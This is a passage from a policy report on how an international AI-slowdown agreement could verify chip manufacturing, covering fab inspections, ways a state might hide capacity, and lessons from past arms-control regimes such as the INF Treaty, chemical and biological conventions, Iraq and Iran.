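The last term needs the most attention. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, with 140 dies on each, cuts 2.8 million dies a month. Suppose half of them work but B reports a yield of 40 percent. B could then write off 280,000 good dies a month as scrap and keep them. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 1.7 million chips a year, more than Huawei will make in 2026. Inspectors would therefore have to count the scrap and watch its destruction. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has a similar rule for finished AI chips, under which a broken chip counts as working until inspectors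 certify its destruction.

Finished chips would travel to data centers with custody records. The same draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, lets inspectors watch the move, and requires each country to update its chip register every 90 days. Each chip would need an identifier that B could not copy. Electronic keys inside chips may not be secure enough, but Harack and colleagues note that glitter glue might be enough if inspectors only check chips occasionally. The flakes settle in a random pattern, which inspectors could photograph and check again on their next visit.

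### Inspecting sites that B did not declare

These steps would cover only what B had declared. For other sites, Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections, which a government could request if it had credible information about a violation. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials could watch it and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

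The notice period suits fabs better than data centers, because B could remove racks of chips in 24 hours but would need weeks to dismantle a lithography machine. The approval rule is a bigger problem. A council initially made up of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so B could block an inspection of its own site. A would learn something from the refusal, but B could always say it was protecting a military secret.

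B might sometimes be telling the truth, because states can use challenge inspections to look at sites for unrelated reasons, as Harack and colleagues warn. They also describe a dilemma for the accuser. If A's evidence comes from a spy or an intercepted message, A could lose that source by presenting the evidence.

### How feasible the proposals consider this

Scher and Thiergart give the most specific ratings. They consider inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs highly feasible and think it could begin in less than a year. They count fewer than 20 fabs that make the most advanced AI chips. They rate tracking materials and components as moderately feasible, in one to three years, but are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Scher and colleagues, an overlapping group, also call monitoring existing chip production "quite feasible."

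Wasil and colleagues are more cautious. They think a country could defeat fab inspections by concealing some of its manufacturing capability, and recommend combining several methods so that one catches what another misses. Harack and colleagues consider monitoring of the chip supply chain important for many agreements, but leave the details to other researchers. Their prediction that states could verify rules on data-center computing after five years of work therefore has little bearing on fabs.

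The high ratings are judgments rather than trial results. They also assume that governments badly want an agreement and will grant access. Above all, they mostly concern whether inspectors could account for every AI chip and stop unauthorized production. A fab could pass both tests while its owner doubled its yield and trained staff for three more fabs.

### Is the supply chain narrow enough to watch?

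Inspection could be feasible because so few companies can do each step of making AI chips. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the makers of high-bandwidth memory dominate their parts of the industry. Scher and colleagues also point out that most AI chips use versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs at only two or three plants. A small group of inspectors could watch these sites, and a country would struggle to copy them in secret.

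This describes the supply chain that serves American companies. Scher and colleagues mention in passing that China has an emerging supply chain of its own but don't examine how well their argument applies to it. The comparison is mixed:

| Bottleneck in the global chain | Closest equivalent in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia designs most AI chips | Huawei leads, but Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others also design them |
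| TSMC makes most advanced logic dies | SMIC has two advanced fabs in Shanghai; companies linked to Huawei are building more in Shenzhen |
| Only ASML makes EUV machines | Fabs use immersion DUV; they have imported 343 machines, and a Shanghai company now makes its own |
| Two or three companies make nearly all HBM | CXMT is the main producer, but half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead |

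China's chip supply chain still has few sites to monitor. A team could watch SMIC's advanced fabs and the lithography factory in Shanghai. But two of the markers are much weaker in China. Lithography machines suitable for AI chips are spread among many fabs that make other things. Scher and colleagues also expect inspectors to recognize AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, but half of this year's Huawei chips have none. To identify those chips, inspectors would have to examine the design for circuits that multiply matrices.

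China's chip supply chain also produces fewer independent records. Foreign sales and customs records can confirm how many machines ASML sold to Chinese fabs, but when a Shanghai toolmaker sells one to a fab in Shenzhen, every record belongs to companies that answer to the same government. Inspectors would have to count machines as they left the toolmaker's factory. This would be fairly easy if they began while only one such factory existed, but harder once several of the roughly thirty organizations in Huawei's lithography effort had machines to sell.

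The count would have to be nearly complete. Ten unregistered machines would be less than 3 percent of those China has imported, but with enough other equipment and memory, they could support production of a million 910C-class chips a year. That is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of Huawei's expected output in 2026. A factory that built 25 machines a year and declared 20 would have ten undeclared machines after two years.

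### Stricter rules for machines than for chips

Scher and colleagues would normally allow countries in the agreement to sell AI chips to each other, provided that inspectors tracked the chips. But they would require both the United States and China to approve every sale or transfer of a machine that makes AI chips, after judging how likely the buyer was to divert the machine or leave the agreement.

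The reason they give for the difference is that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making them for much longer. At Brown and Khan's rate, a single lithography machine could support a million chips over ten years, so approving one machine would allow far more future computing power than approving a large shipment of chips. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry under its protection, and then withdraws.

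The rule covers sales within a country as well as between countries. Washington could stop the Shanghai toolmaker from supplying SMIC, and Beijing could stop an American company from selling etching machines to Intel. Each government would control the other's expansion, which would address the growth problem directly, but both would find the rule hard to accept. It would be especially hard for China, which has spent years trying to free its chip industry from American vetoes.

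But the draft also lets member countries freely trade equipment for other advanced chips, and it defines AI equipment by what it makes. B could equip a large fab for phone chips, run it as declared, and then change the masks to make AI chips after leaving the agreement. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every machine capable of making AI chips, which would let each government veto the factories that supply the other's phones and cars.

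A second gap is that companies that build machines for their own fabs could argue that they had not sold or transferred anything. The agreement could be worded to close this gap, but wording could not stop the growth that comes from using existing machines better, as Huawei did by switching to smaller dies.

Scher and colleagues would also let the two governments cap the number of AI chips that countries make each year, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Inspectors at packaging plants could check such a cap. It would limit B's stock of chips, but B could comply while its unused capacity grew.

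### What inspectors would struggle to measure

By counting finished chips, inspectors could determine almost exactly how many B was making. In the earlier example of estimating output from outside, the top of the likely range was 3.9 times the bottom. But A also wants to know how many chips B could make after a breakout, when every suitable wafer might go to AI. Inspectors would know the number of wafers, but if they knew only that the yield was between 20 and 50 percent, their highest estimate would still be two and a half times the lowest.

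Inspectors could calculate a fab's yield by counting both good dies and scrap, but the result would only be a minimum. If B cared more about hiding its progress than about current output, it could scrap some dies that worked. A fab with a true yield of 50 percent that threw away two of every five good dies would appear to have a yield of 30 percent. This would normally be a large sacrifice, but it would be much smaller under a cap on AI chips because B could not use the extra dies anyway.

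Process research is harder to check. The draft treaty would restrict research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips, which could let a country make chips outside the monitored system. To enforce its research limits, Scher and colleagues suggest interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors stationed inside high-risk organizations. They think monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because the main chip companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. They argue that no small group could build a fab alone.

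That is a good argument about rogue engineers, but the concern here is a state and its largest companies. Research and routine work also overlap inside a fab. For example, engineers try a new cleaning step on a few wafers and adopt it if fewer dies fail. An auditor would have to decide whether each change was maintenance or a forbidden advance, and a fab may make hundreds a year.

Inspectors could visit a declared laboratory and confirm that it had a prototype lithography machine. To judge how well it worked, they would also need to know how much light it produced, how accurately it aligned one layer with the next, and how many hours it ran between failures. The staff could deliberately run it badly during the visit. Inspectors could be more confident once the machine moved to a fab and printed wafers every day, but by then B would have finished most of the development.

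Engineers' skill is the hardest thing to measure. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the hundreds or thousands of people with expertise in frontier AI, chip design or chipmaking, to confirm that they are not working on secret projects. Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors could rely on access to staff when the stakes are high, because a state could keep witnesses away from them or give sensitive jobs only to people it trusted. China's EUV team already works under false names. Even perfect tracking would show only where engineers worked, and those who made phone chips at a legal fab during the agreement would still become better at making AI chips.

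### What inspections would cost the inspected side

Harack and colleagues think that letting an inspector see a data center's building, racks and cables would reveal very little of value. Seeing inside a fab would reveal more, because an experienced engineer can infer a good deal about how the fab produces its chips from the make, number and order of the machines. Production records contain the recipes, meaning the exact temperatures, gas flows and timings for hundreds of steps, which companies guard as trade secrets. The masks carry the designs of customers who may have nothing to do with AI and never agreed to an inspection.

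B would also worry about how A might use the information. Washington could use a list of imported parts to choose its next export controls, and floor plans and details of power connections would help a saboteur. Coe and Vaynman described this problem.

Inspections could also expose the secrets of the side that is ahead. SMIC's first 7 nm chip already looked like a close copy of TSMC's work. If Chinese inspectors spent months inside the fabs that make Nvidia's chips, they might gain the knowledge that Chinese fabs lack, and inspections meant to reveal China's progress could speed it up.

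Managed access reduces these drawbacks by limiting inspectors to what they need for a particular check. Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have worked around covered equipment, followed restricted routes, and measured an object's weight and outer dimensions. Modern fabs are well suited to some of these methods. Wafers travel between machines in closed boxes that usually hold 25, so inspectors could confirm 20,000 wafer starts a month by counting about 800 boxes, without seeing a wafer. Cameras could film the base of a lithography machine but not its screen. Inspectors might also stay outside and check what left through the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants under the INF Treaty.

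These limits work best for the things that are easiest to count. Inspectors who count boxes of wafers can't tell whether the dies are for phones or for AI, or how many of them work. For A to learn the yield, someone would have to see data that B wants to hide.

The inspectors could be neutral. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent verification authorities and ways of sharing production data that protect companies' secrets. Its main concern, however, is tampering rather than capacity, specifically how a buyer or government could be sure that nobody had altered a chip between its design and the end of production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

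Tampering would matter if a slowdown agreement relied on security features inside chips, because a fab could build in a way around them. To find a hidden change, an examiner has to compare tiny structures with the original design. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that such examinations usually destroy the chip and need costly equipment and many hours of work, so nobody can examine every chip. Estimating capacity is a different inspection job that mostly requires reliable totals, which are much cheaper to collect but may be just as secret.

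A neutral authority of the kind that Ilhan and colleagues propose could be adapted to check chip-making capacity. It could receive B's full production records and answer only agreed questions, so A would not learn B's yield or recipe. It might report whether the count of dies balanced, or whether B's capacity to make AI chips had grown by more than half in the past year. A could use the second answer to distinguish growth of 40 percent from growth of 60 percent, which it could not do in the earlier example.

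Both sides would have to trust the authority. A would need to know that the records were genuine, so the authority would have to compare them with its own counts of wafers, chips and scrap. B would need to know that the authority's staff were not passing the data to A and that A could not break into the authority's computers, because one successful intrusion would expose B's whole industry.

### Could B hide a fab?

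B could also try to keep a whole fab out of the system. Scher and Thiergart write that building a chip supply chain covertly "appears very difficult," and think that rules backed by whistleblower programs might be enough to detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten are even more confident. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum.

Both sides have good reason to agree while China depends on imports. A hidden fab would need lithography machines and hundreds of other tools that foreign companies install and repair. It would also need a steady supply of pure gases, light-sensitive chemicals and blank wafers. It would draw a lot of power day and night, and its engineers would have to leave jobs at other fabs, where colleagues would notice. B would have to conceal all of this for the years it takes to build a fab and start production.

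If B made its own tools, it could conceal the purchases much more easily. The table shows the possible effect, using invented chances that each kind of evidence would expose the fab in a given year:

| Evidence | B imports its tools | B makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and service of machines | 40% | 5% |
| Materials and spare parts | 15% | 5% |
| Construction, heat and power | 20% | 20% |
| Staff, spies and whistleblowers | 15% | 15% |
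| **Chance of exposure within a year** | **65%** | **39%** |
| **Chance of staying hidden for four years** | **1.4%** | **14%** |

In both cases the fab is still more likely than not to be found, but B's chance of hiding it rises tenfold. The calculation treats each year and each kind of evidence as independent, which overstates the inspectors' chance of finding the fab. If B found a reliable way to disguise the building, for example, A would probably miss it in satellite images every year. A might also discover a site without realizing what it was, just as analysts still disagree about who owns one of the Shenzhen plants.

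For that reason, B would probably do better to misdescribe a fab than to hide it. It could declare a plant for car chips and install a few advanced lines in one wing. The car-chip production would explain the power use, deliveries and staff. Inspectors allowed to walk through the whole building could find the machines, but managed access might keep them out of that wing. Wasil and colleagues have this kind of evasion in mind when they warn about concealed manufacturing capability.

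Scher and Thiergart warn that very advanced AI might invent new ways to make advanced chips, which would bypass a verification system built around today's machines and suppliers. Inspectors might then fail to recognize a fab.

Even so, a secret fab would be a strange choice for a government that mainly wanted to be stronger when the agreement ended, because it would risk exposure, sanctions and the collapse of the agreement. Unless the agreement limited declared capacity, B could legally gain much of the same strength by building phone-chip fabs open to inspection and learning to run them well.

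## How earlier agreements monitored a rival's industry

No arms control treaty has limited chipmaking, but inspectors have spent years at the gates of missile factories, inside civilian chemical plants and in workshops that made parts for uranium centrifuges. American intelligence analysts also spent much of the Cold War trying to assess the Soviet chip industry from outside. Their experience is the best available evidence of how much a state will let a rival see and how much the rival can learn from it.

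### Missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and never make more. The production ban was hard to check at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city in the Urals, because a plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters.

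The negotiators chose portal monitoring. Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the plant's gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol its fence, but they could never go inside. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also look inside a canister of their choice. If the plant had shipped 80 canisters a year and hidden banned missiles in eight of them, these openings alone would have had a 59 percent chance of exposing the fraud within a year and a 93 percent chance within three.

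Soviet inspectors had similar rights at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They could measure any cargo above an agreed size. The United States offered Magna mainly for reciprocity.

The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, called CargoScan, still wasn't working in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect (Federation of American Scientists). According to The Moscow Times (2015), Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. An AI agreement that depended on untested instruments would run the same political risk.

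Portal monitoring covered new output. For the existing stock, each side declared its missiles and launchers, and inspectors counted them. The American inspection agency's official history, republished as *On-Site Inspections INF Treaty* (2019), reports that US teams inspected 129 Soviet sites in the first 60 days. The two sides recorded 7,681 items in total. General Roland Lajoie, who ran the agency, said that inspectors came back more confident about the sites they had visited, but that they were not free to inspect any place at any time.

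No banned missile is known to have left Votkinsk while inspectors were monitoring the plant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* describes American concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 until the United States withdrew in 2019, but the right to portal monitoring had expired long before then. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, mostly thanks to national technical means. Baker also notes that the New START treaty of 2010 dropped portal monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

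Inspectors at a fab's gate would have a harder job than those at a missile plant, partly because one person can carry a sealed box of 25 wafers, while a missile stage fills a railcar. At 140 dies per wafer and a 50 percent yield, the box holds enough good dies for 875 Ascend 950 chips. Once fitted with memory and packaged, those chips would equal about 440 H100s, or 27 times the largest cluster that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Inspectors would therefore have to search small vehicles and hand luggage as well as freight.

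The INF Treaty also set the permitted number of missiles at zero, so a single SS-20 would have proved a violation. Under a slowdown agreement that allowed chip production, finding an AI chip at the gate would not prove a violation. The Americans never entered the plant, so they could not see how quickly it could expand or how much its missiles were improving.

### Inspecting civilian chemical plants

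Chemical plants resemble fabs more than missile plants do, because most of their customers are civilian. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink, but it can also be converted to mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the chemicals of concern and sets a threshold for each. A company that makes more than one metric ton of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and above ten tons its plant is open to inspection. Many plants that make no listed chemical are also open to inspection, because they could switch to making one.

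The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They give 48 hours' notice before visiting plants that make chemicals in thiodiglycol's class, and 120 hours for less sensitive plants. They compare the plant's records with its equipment and stocks, and can take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. A procedure called managed access lets the company hide its trade secrets. The OPCW makes about 240 of these visits in a normal year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so the average plant gets a visit about every 20 years. Inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals.

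Commercial secrecy did not prevent inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main American chemical trade association helped work out the rules and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. Companies could accept inspections limited to checking whether a plant was making or diverting a listed chemical, because inspectors could do this without learning why one company's process is cheaper than another's.

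The routine visits have turned up mistakes in declarations, but they aren't known to have exposed a weapons program. Governments that had such programs kept them elsewhere. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

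The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not include Novichok agents until 2020, decades after Soviet chemists invented them. A list of controlled chipmaking machines or processes would have the same weakness, and chip technology changes much faster than nerve agents do.

Any member of the convention can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, even against Syria or Russia. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing and retaliation whatever they find, so the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft might also go unused.

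Routine chemical inspections cover the output of declared plants and, to some extent, their capacity, but not weapons research in government laboratories.

### The inspection protocol for biological weapons

Negotiators could not use the same thresholds for biology. A few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so the amount in storage matters little. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons program through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Western governments grasped the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

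From 1995, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added verification to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and production plants. Officials from a new international body would have made short visits to sites chosen at random and could have investigated suspected violations.

Drug companies objected to the random visits because a visitor might learn something about valuable secrets, such as a company's production strain and its growing conditions, from a label or the arrangement of the equipment. The American drug industry's trade association lobbied against them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would endanger trade secrets and biodefense work without catching a determined cheat. The talks collapsed that year, and nothing has replaced the protocol.

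Washington had other reasons besides commercial secrecy. It was running secret biodefense projects that it didn't want to explain, and it feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. European governments, some with large drug industries of their own, were ready to accept the text. But commercial secrecy also damaged the protocol indirectly, because negotiators had reassured companies by giving the host government wide control over what visitors could see, which made it easier for critics to call the visits useless. Fab inspections could fail in the same way if managed access hid yields and recipes so well that State A learned nothing about State B's progress.

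### Iraq's dual-use industry in the 1990s

Iraq is the main case in which inspectors tried to work out what a country's whole dual-use industry was for. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its longer-range missiles, and imposed long-term monitoring to keep Iraq from rebuilding them. Iraq accepted the monitoring plans only in late 1993, under heavy sanctions.

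In Iraq, the UN commission UNSCOM monitored hundreds of sites, including breweries, vaccine plants, pesticide works and machine shops. It tagged dual-use machines, installed more than a hundred cameras and took air samples. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers had to report sales of dual-use goods to the UN. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, did the same for nuclear items. Inspectors could arrive without notice and, in principle, enter any site.

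Even with this access, inspectors took about four years to prove what one important Iraqi plant had been for. Iraq said the plant, Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, made animal feed. Inspectors first went there in 1991 and were suspicious, but found no weapons. The breakthrough came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of bacterial growth medium in 1988, though its hospitals needed only a fraction of a ton each year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tons of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted it had loaded the agents into weapons. Inspectors demolished Al Hakam in 1996.

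The tons of imported material that Iraq could not account for were clearer evidence than the buildings and fermenters at Al Hakam. Inspectors could detect the shortfall because foreign suppliers had kept records that Iraq could not alter. Counting dies and scrap in a fab is a similar method, but a self-sufficient chip industry would leave few such outside records.

Monitoring stopped in December 1998, when the inspectors left just before American and British air strikes. They returned for a few months before the 2003 invasion. By then the United States was claiming that Iraq had bought aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges. The IAEA examined Iraq's records and the tubes, and reported that the tubes were probably for rockets. After the invasion, an American-led team of more than a thousand people searched the country. The team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile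 in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program.

UNSCOM and the IAEA had largely kept Iraq disarmed, with the help of sanctions. They had covered its stock, output and capacity well, but they could not remove what its scientists knew. The search team found that Saddam Hussein had hoped to use that knowledge once sanctions ended. The inspectors also could not convince Washington that Iraq was disarmed, partly because Iraq had lied so often.

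No power has accepted this kind of access without first being defeated, and Iraq's experience gives others a reason to refuse. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Coe and Vaynman described this danger to inspected states.

### Centrifuge parts in Iran

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers included unusually close monitoring of a supply chain. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, and a country that secretly stockpiled their parts could quickly equip a hidden plant. The deal therefore let the IAEA monitor two components, rotor tubes and bellows, for 20 years. The rotor tube spins faster than sound, and the bellows are thin joints that let a long rotor flex. Both are hard to make, and few other products need them.

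Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran declared its stock of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and the workshops that made them. The IAEA used cameras and seals to monitor production, including the machines that shaped the tubes. Inspectors could then check that every tube was in a centrifuge, in storage or destroyed. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew.

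Capacity was harder to limit. In July 2018, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, announced a factory that could make rotors for up to 60 centrifuges a day. He said Iran had built it during the negotiations but delayed starting it. The deal allowed Iran 5,060 working centrifuges at its main enrichment plant, and at the announced rate the factory could make rotors for that many in about 12 weeks. Outsiders could not confirm the rate. If it was roughly right, Iran had prepared to expand well beyond the deal's limits before the deal was three years old.

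Inspectors' knowledge of an industry can quickly go out of date when they lose access, as happened under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors the extra access that the deal required. The IAEA's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held on to the footage, and in 2022 it removed the cameras. The IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many rotors, bellows and centrifuges Iran had. Even if inspectors returned, they would have to rely on Iran's own account for part of what it had made in their absence. Inspectors in a slowdown agreement could lose track of lithography machines in the same way.

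### What the CIA made of Soviet chips

No treaty covered Soviet chip plants, so American analysts used much the same methods that analysts of China's chip industry use today. They read Soviet catalogs and technical journals, tracked purchases of Western machines, and had Soviet chips examined.

Two American assessments from 1985 gave the same estimate of the Soviet lag in chip technology but described different trends. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, a secret study, put the lag in microprocessors at four to six years and forecast that it would grow. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a public white paper, gave the same lag for microelectronics as a whole but said it had shrunk rapidly from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s.

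The white paper emphasized that the Soviets had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment and had almost finished a program of new buildings for military chip production. The CIA study compared the dates when equivalent American and Soviet products first reached customers. It added that the American lead in computers would be at least several years longer if the comparison included volume and quality.

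The public documents were also written to persuade. The white paper's stated aim was to help protect Western technology. CIA director William Casey had called for stricter enforcement of export controls in CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), an article that put the Soviet lag at about five years, down from ten. Casey wrote that all Soviet monolithic integrated circuits were copies of American designs. The secret study was more careful. It concluded that most Soviet microprocessors probably followed American models, but reported that one chip, which an American firm had received in 1978, showed the Soviets could design their own.

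Machines and buildings were poor evidence of output. A Japanese company had equipped a memory factory in Yerevan to make 120 million bits of memory a year. According to the secret study, the factory made fewer than 8 million bits in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity, because Soviet metals were poor. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) cited an estimate that the Soviet industry as a whole could have made more than ten times as many chips in the same plants with American equipment and processes. By that estimate, an analyst who assumed American productivity per square meter of factory would have overestimated Soviet output more than tenfold.

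The CIA's own estimate of output was hardly better. From what it called fragmentary information, it suspected that the Soviets made between a thousandth and a hundredth as many microprocessors as the 60 million that non-Communist companies had shipped in 1983, which works out to between 60,000 and 600,000. This tenfold range is about as wide as the one in the earlier example of estimating chip output from outside.

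The analysts were more convincing on why the Soviets lagged. Managers had to meet production quotas, so they avoided new products and neglected quality. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done. Thirty ministries had a part in making personal computers. Low production volumes also slowed learning. American companies credited much of their improvement in yield to the number of chips they made. The 1987 study found that Soviet managers spent much of their time trying to secure supplies, while American managers spent much of theirs learning about customers and technology.

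In 1985 the CIA expected the Soviets to start producing 256-kilobit memory chips in the late 1980s, and in September 1987 it reported that initial series production had begun. It also gave about even odds of a major Soviet breakthrough in a field such as optical computing, but none is known to have followed. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) reported that outside experts expected the Soviet Union to be five to ten years behind in 1995. They were right that it would not catch up, but they also expected it to keep its party-dominated system, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

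The agency was therefore fairly good at judging progress, but its question was easier than State A's would be. Policy was much the same whether the gap was four years or six, whereas State A would need to distinguish 40 percent growth from 60 percent. The lag also varied by field. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released with CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind overall but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

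The CIA's explanation also fits China poorly, because Chinese chipmakers compete with one another, sell to demanding customers such as Huawei, and have hired engineers from TSMC and ASML. If the American government assumed that Chinese factories waste their machines as Soviet ones did, it would probably underestimate those factories.

### Did narrow targets work better?

These cases suggest that monitors succeed when they track a specific item or chokepoint and fail when they have to judge the purpose of a whole industry.

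| Case | What monitors had to find out | Result | What they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Whether one plant was shipping a banned missile | No known violation there | Stock, output |
| Chemical convention | Whether declared plants made or diverted listed chemicals | No known diversion, but states hid weapons elsewhere | Output, some capacity |
| Biological protocol | Whether declared sites were peaceful | Never took effect | Would have covered some capacity |
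| Iraq | What a whole dual-use industry was for | Iraq did not rearm, but Washington was not convinced | Stock, output, capacity |
| Iran deal | How many centrifuge parts Iran made | Reliable counts until Iran ended access | Stock, output, some capacity |
| Soviet chips | How far an industry lagged, and why | Right about direction and causes, vague about output | Progress |

The INF Treaty and the Iran deal fit the rule. The biological protocol fits it less well, because it failed in negotiation and nobody tested its inspections. The protocol is better evidence of which inspections governments will accept than of what inspectors can find.

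Iraq is an exception to the rule, because inspectors there had to judge an entire industry and mostly succeeded. They needed sanctions that restricted imports, at least one important defector, and years of access following a military defeat. Inspectors may therefore be able to answer a broad question, but under conditions that neither Beijing nor Washington would accept. The CIA's work on Soviet chips is also a partial exception, because the agency judged that industry roughly correctly without any inspections.

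Older nuclear safeguards tracked the right item, nuclear material, but inspectors checked only what states had declared. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq were there to confirm that declared material was where it should be, and it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was building secret facilities to make new material. Baker lists Iran, Libya and Syria as other countries that built secret nuclear facilities under the same type of safeguards. Yet no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared plant.

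A better rule would be that monitoring works when a specific item has to pass through places that inspectors can watch. Advanced chips meet this condition as long as only a few fabs and packaging plants can make them, but yields and engineers' skill don't. The evidence for this rule is thin because governments tend to sign treaties about things they expect to be able to check, so there are few failed attempts to monitor anything harder.

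### What carries over to chips

Baker reviewed nuclear nonproliferation, American and Soviet arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest widely used monitoring system has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging but short. Few states have tried to cheat under those systems, and Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a failure that was kept secret.

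Baker concludes that careful preparation could reduce the main problems of verifying an AI agreement to ones that governments managed in the nuclear case. This conclusion concerns the use of chips in data centers, so it offers only indirect support for monitoring fabs. Some of the political history applies more directly. Countries most resisted inspection of the stages of the nuclear supply chain where they led. For example, big uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining. Similarly, Taiwan might most resist inspection of fabs, and the Netherlands inspection of lithography. Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. The United States would probably have to make a similar offer for American fabs.

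Baker also found that the strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Governments that want to inspect fabs in 2032 might therefore benefit from agreeing on modest verification measures much sooner.

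Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took the IAEA's methods apart and assessed 24 separate tools for use on AI. The IAEA combines what states declare, what its inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources, and looks for contradictions among them. Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

- **A database of public information**, which the IAEA updates twice a day with news, research papers and commercial announcements. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without any government's consent.
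- **Voluntary reporting**, in which states share trade data and other information beyond what they owe. Krawec gives this a medium rating, because AI companies would have to agree to it.
- **Itemized inventories** of all the nuclear material at a site. The AI version would list the hardware in a data center. Krawec rates it low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

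The same order would probably hold for chip factories, which Krawec did not assess. It is also roughly the reverse of a ranking by how much State A would learn. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk collect public information on China's chips, but their estimates have very wide ranges. State A would learn far more from an inventory of every lithography machine and wafer.

The comparison with nuclear agreements is limited because chips differ from nuclear materials and weapons. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Chips emit nothing distinctive, and factories ship them by the million. A limit on fabs could also raise the price of phones and cars, whereas civilians don't buy missiles or plutonium.

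Chip inspectors have two advantages over nuclear inspectors. Hidden AI chips lose most of their value within several years, while a hidden store of plutonium would still be usable in a century. Making chips is also much harder than enriching uranium. Pakistan and North Korea both built centrifuge plants, but no country can yet make the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

Unlike chips, plutonium also doesn't improve. The IAEA has long treated 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so an inspector's count from 20 years ago still represents about the same number of bombs. But if Huawei's 2028 chip delivers the promised fourfold gain in performance, a cap of one million chips a year would permit four times as much new computing power, and inspectors could still report full compliance every year. Governments would have to cap total performance instead, and inspectors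 would have to test each new design to know how much of the cap each chip used.

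## Agreements designed to need less verification

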